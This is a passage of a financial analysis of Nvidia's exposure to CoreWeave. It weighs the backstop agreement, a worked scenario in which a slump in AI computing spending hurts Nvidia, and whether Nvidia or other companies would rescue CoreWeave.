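Even these percentages overstate how much the backstop would help. Nvidia's payments would only replace rent that CoreWeave had expected from other customers, and CoreWeave would have to spend some of the money on power, staff and buildings. The backstop could keep one loan out of trouble if it covered the right servers, but it was too small to deal with $11 billion of debt in one year.

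### Why Nvidia's losses would come together

CoreWeave's chip purchases, its share price and its need for the backstop all depend on how much customers will pay for AI computing, so a slump in that spending would hurt Nvidia in all three ways at once.

Suppose CoreWeave normally buys $26 billion of products from Nvidia a year, but a slump halves its orders, leaves half the covered capacity empty and makes CoreWeave's shares worthless.

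| Effect on Nvidia | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lost gross profit on $13 billion of sales, at a 75 percent margin | $9.75 billion in a year |
| Loss of its CoreWeave shares, at $48 each | $2.27 billion once |
| Backstop payments | $0.48 billion in a year |

The lost sales would be Nvidia's largest loss, and it would have lost them even if it had never bought CoreWeave shares or promised to rent its GPUs. In this example, the shares and rental commitments make Nvidia's loss from CoreWeave about 28 percent larger, before counting any computing it receives in return or any credit it has extended.

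Nvidia could easily absorb this loss, since its net income was about $65 billion in the October quarter alone. But a slump that halved CoreWeave's orders would also affect Nvidia's other customers and guarantees.

### Whether Nvidia would have to rescue CoreWeave

Some of CoreWeave's debt would look safer if CoreWeave's failure would hurt Nvidia so much that Nvidia had to prevent it. Nvidia has the money to do so. Refinancing all $10.97 billion of the principal due in 2027 would take about 17 percent of Nvidia's net income for one quarter, and Nvidia might get the money back later.

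Nvidia would also have reasons to help CoreWeave. A CoreWeave bankruptcy could frighten lenders away from other neoclouds, which are among Nvidia's fastest-growing customers. If lenders sold CoreWeave's GPUs quickly, buyers might choose them over new ones, and the chips securing loans to other companies would lose value. Nvidia could avoid much of this damage by lending CoreWeave money or giving it longer to pay for equipment.

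But the backstop's only known legal duty is for Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave has delivered and can't sell, and the order might end if CoreWeave became insolvent. Nothing in the published terms requires Nvidia to repay CoreWeave's lenders. Nvidia has also been paid for most of the chips already in CoreWeave's data centers, though it may still be owed for some sold on credit. It could use its money to help another customer buy new chips instead of repaying CoreWeave's banks and bondholders.

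A rescue could cause other problems for Nvidia. Customers such as Microsoft and Amazon might object if it owned a cloud company that competes with them. A larger stake might also force Nvidia to include a share of CoreWeave's losses in its own results while the SEC was already examining its accounts. Lenders might then take bigger risks with other neoclouds because they expected Nvidia to rescue those too.

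CoreWeave's bondholders did not seem to expect Nvidia to rescue the company. Its bonds yielded 16 percent, about 9 percentage points more than the Meta loan. If investors expected to lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default, the extra yield would compensate them for roughly a 15 percent chance of default each year. The implied chance could be lower, because some of the extra yield may compensate investors for the bonds' volatility, but investors who were sure Nvidia would step in would have accepted a much lower yield.

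Other companies also have reasons to keep CoreWeave's data centers running. Meta and Microsoft need the computing they have reserved, so they could pay further in advance or take over the servers they use. Applied Digital, a CoreWeave landlord, has about $11 billion that depends on CoreWeave, according to Faisal, and might accept lower rent for a while rather than leave a building empty. Lenders who offered at least $8 billion for the Meta loan might refinance other debts backed by a strong customer.

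A buyer could acquire all of CoreWeave. Its shares were worth $22.4 billion on November 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026). Adding its debt and leases brings the total to nearly $89 billion. The five largest AI spenders were expected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, so one of them could conceivably afford it. In a bankruptcy, these companies could instead bid for individual data centers and leave much of the parent company's debt behind.

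These alternatives make a full rescue by Nvidia less likely, because the computers could keep running even if CoreWeave's shareholders and some of its creditors lost their money. Nvidia would have more reason to help with a particular data center, especially an unfinished one that still needed Nvidia chips, than to pay off the parent company's bonds.
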